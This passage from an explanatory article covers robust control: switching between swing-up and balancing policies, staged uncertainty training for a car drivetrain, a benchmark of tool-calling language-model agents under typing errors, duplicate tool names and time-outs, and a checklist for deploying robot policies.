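Switching between the two policies needed further tuning. With a single threshold, the system can alternate rapidly between policies when the pole is near it. Xu and Tran therefore set wider limits for leaving the balancing policy than for entering it. After a larger push, the swing-up policy could take over again and bring the pole back. The whole manoeuvre typically took 15 to 40 seconds on the machine, while the swing-up alone took about two seconds in simulation.

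### Adding uncertainties one at a time

A car's drivetrain has play between its gear teeth, parts whose stiffness varies and signals that arrive late. A policy trained on all of these at once may never learn to handle any of them well. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems*, argue that randomising many factors together makes the task harder and often produces overly cautious policies.

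They add the uncertainties in stages. If there are $N$ of them, stage $t$ uses the set

$$\xi^{(t)}=\{\xi_1,\xi_2,\dots,\xi_t\}$$

and keeps the remaining factors at their normal values. For example, the policy might first learn with variable stiffness and then with variable stiffness and play in the gears. A network that trains on a new condition can lose what it learned earlier, so the method penalises changes to weights that mattered in previous stages.

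A controller designed from a simple linear model of the drivetrain runs throughout, and the policy learns only a correction to that controller's command. The policy therefore starts from a reasonable baseline and needs less training data. For example, if the linear controller commands a torque of 10 and the policy adds −2, the motor receives 8.

This design requires a usable linear model, which engineers often have for a drivetrain but rarely for a humanoid that repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the floor. Training optimises average performance across conditions, so it doesn't guard against poor performance in the worst one. Yonezawa and colleagues tested the method in numerical experiments on a drivetrain model. A practical advantage is that an engineer can switch off the policy's correction if it looks wrong and leave the linear controller running, provided that controller is stable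 on the real machine.

### Language-model agents that call tools

Similar problems arise when a policy's actions are calls to software. A language-model agent may look up an order, query a database or book a flight by naming a tool and filling in its parameters. In practice, people make typing errors, two tools can have the same name, and services time out. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 22 such disturbances, most based on faults reported by software developers. It has 199 tasks and 3,522 disturbed versions of them.

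They also applied domain randomisation to training. They started from ToolRL, a published recipe that uses reinforcement learning to teach language models to call tools. They replaced its 4,000 training examples with disturbed ones and left the training program unchanged. The disturbances affected the text the agent reads, the list of tools, and the descriptions of the tools' cost and speed. Runtime errors, such as time-outs, never appeared in training.

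The table compares the new model with one trained on the ordinary examples. Both have three billion parameters. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to undisturbed tasks.

| Disturbance | Example | Ordinary training | Disturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing error in the request | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 14.3 | 14.7 |
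| Reward | Misleading description of a tool's cost | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Runtime | Time-out on the first call | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The gap on runtime errors narrowed by 8.4 points, or about 27%, although the model had never trained on them. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed at roughly 64%, so the gap narrowed because accuracy improved on tasks with errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on difficult inputs made the model more likely to try again after an error.

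The failures fit this explanation. With ordinary training, the model failed 808 of about 1,190 runtime tests, and in 380 of those failures it made no further call. With disturbed training, it failed 702 tests and made no further call in only about 240 of them. Failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the tests where the model had previously stopped became successes and others became wrong calls. Behaviour changed in the expected direction, but these counts don't prove that persistence caused the improvement.

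The test also rewards retrying. Every error occurs on the first call and then disappears, so a correct second call always earns full credit. In real use, retrying doesn't fix a missing password, and repeating a payment that only appeared to fail can charge a customer twice.

Training made no difference to how the model handled the action disturbances. Zhou and colleagues think the model's size limits its ability to distinguish tools with the same name. Their results for other models are consistent with this. In one family, the loss fell from 15.6 points with eight billion parameters to 9.0 with 14 billion, and disappeared with 32 billion. But size didn't reliably help against runtime errors. In another family, the loss from these errors rose from 29.6 points with eight billion parameters to 39.6 with 32 billion.

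In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained only on observation and action disturbances, and accuracy on reward disturbances rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when they included reward disturbances in a training set of the same size. Training only on the other two types therefore gave a little over a third of the gain from including reward disturbances. All of the tasks involve a single request, so the results don't show whether small errors would accumulate over a long job.

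### A deployment checklist

1. **Measure real delays and noise.** Record when each sensor reading arrives, when the network finishes and when the motor responds. Look at the slowest decisions as well as the average, because a robot can fall after a single late command. Record the sensors while the machine stands still and while it moves, since vibration can add noise. Then check that the training ranges include these values, and test somewhat beyond them.

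2. **Rank disturbances by the harm they do.** Change one at a time, by an amount that the machine will exceed equally rarely in each case, such as once in 100 hours. Record both the loss of performance and any broken safety limits. The drawer test shows why success alone is not enough, and the blur test shows why the apparent size of a change is a poor guide. The most harmful disturbances deserve most of the extra training and, where possible, better hardware.

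3. **Test combinations.** With eight disturbances at four levels each, there are 65,536 ways to combine all eight, but only 448 ways to combine two. Testing every pair in simulation is practical. Add the larger combinations that appear in the machine's records, such as a low battery, a heavy load and a slow network connection on the same afternoon. Use the few real trials for the cases in which the simulator is least reliable.

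4. **Keep a fallback controller.** It can be a simple controller that slows the machine, holds its position or lowers it to the ground. Simply cutting the power is safe for many robot arms with brakes, but a humanoid would fall. Decide in advance what triggers the change, such as a late command or a joint close to its limit, and leave enough time for the fallback to work. Use different thresholds for switching over and switching back, and test the change while the machine is moving.

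5. **Monitor after release.** Begin with few machines, low speeds and reduced force. Record delays, costs and every use of the fallback, and compare them with the training ranges, because motors wear and software updates can add delay. Add each new kind of failure to the tests before retraining. Then run all the old tests again on the new policy before installing it, since a policy that learns to handle a new fault may have lost its protection against an earlier one.
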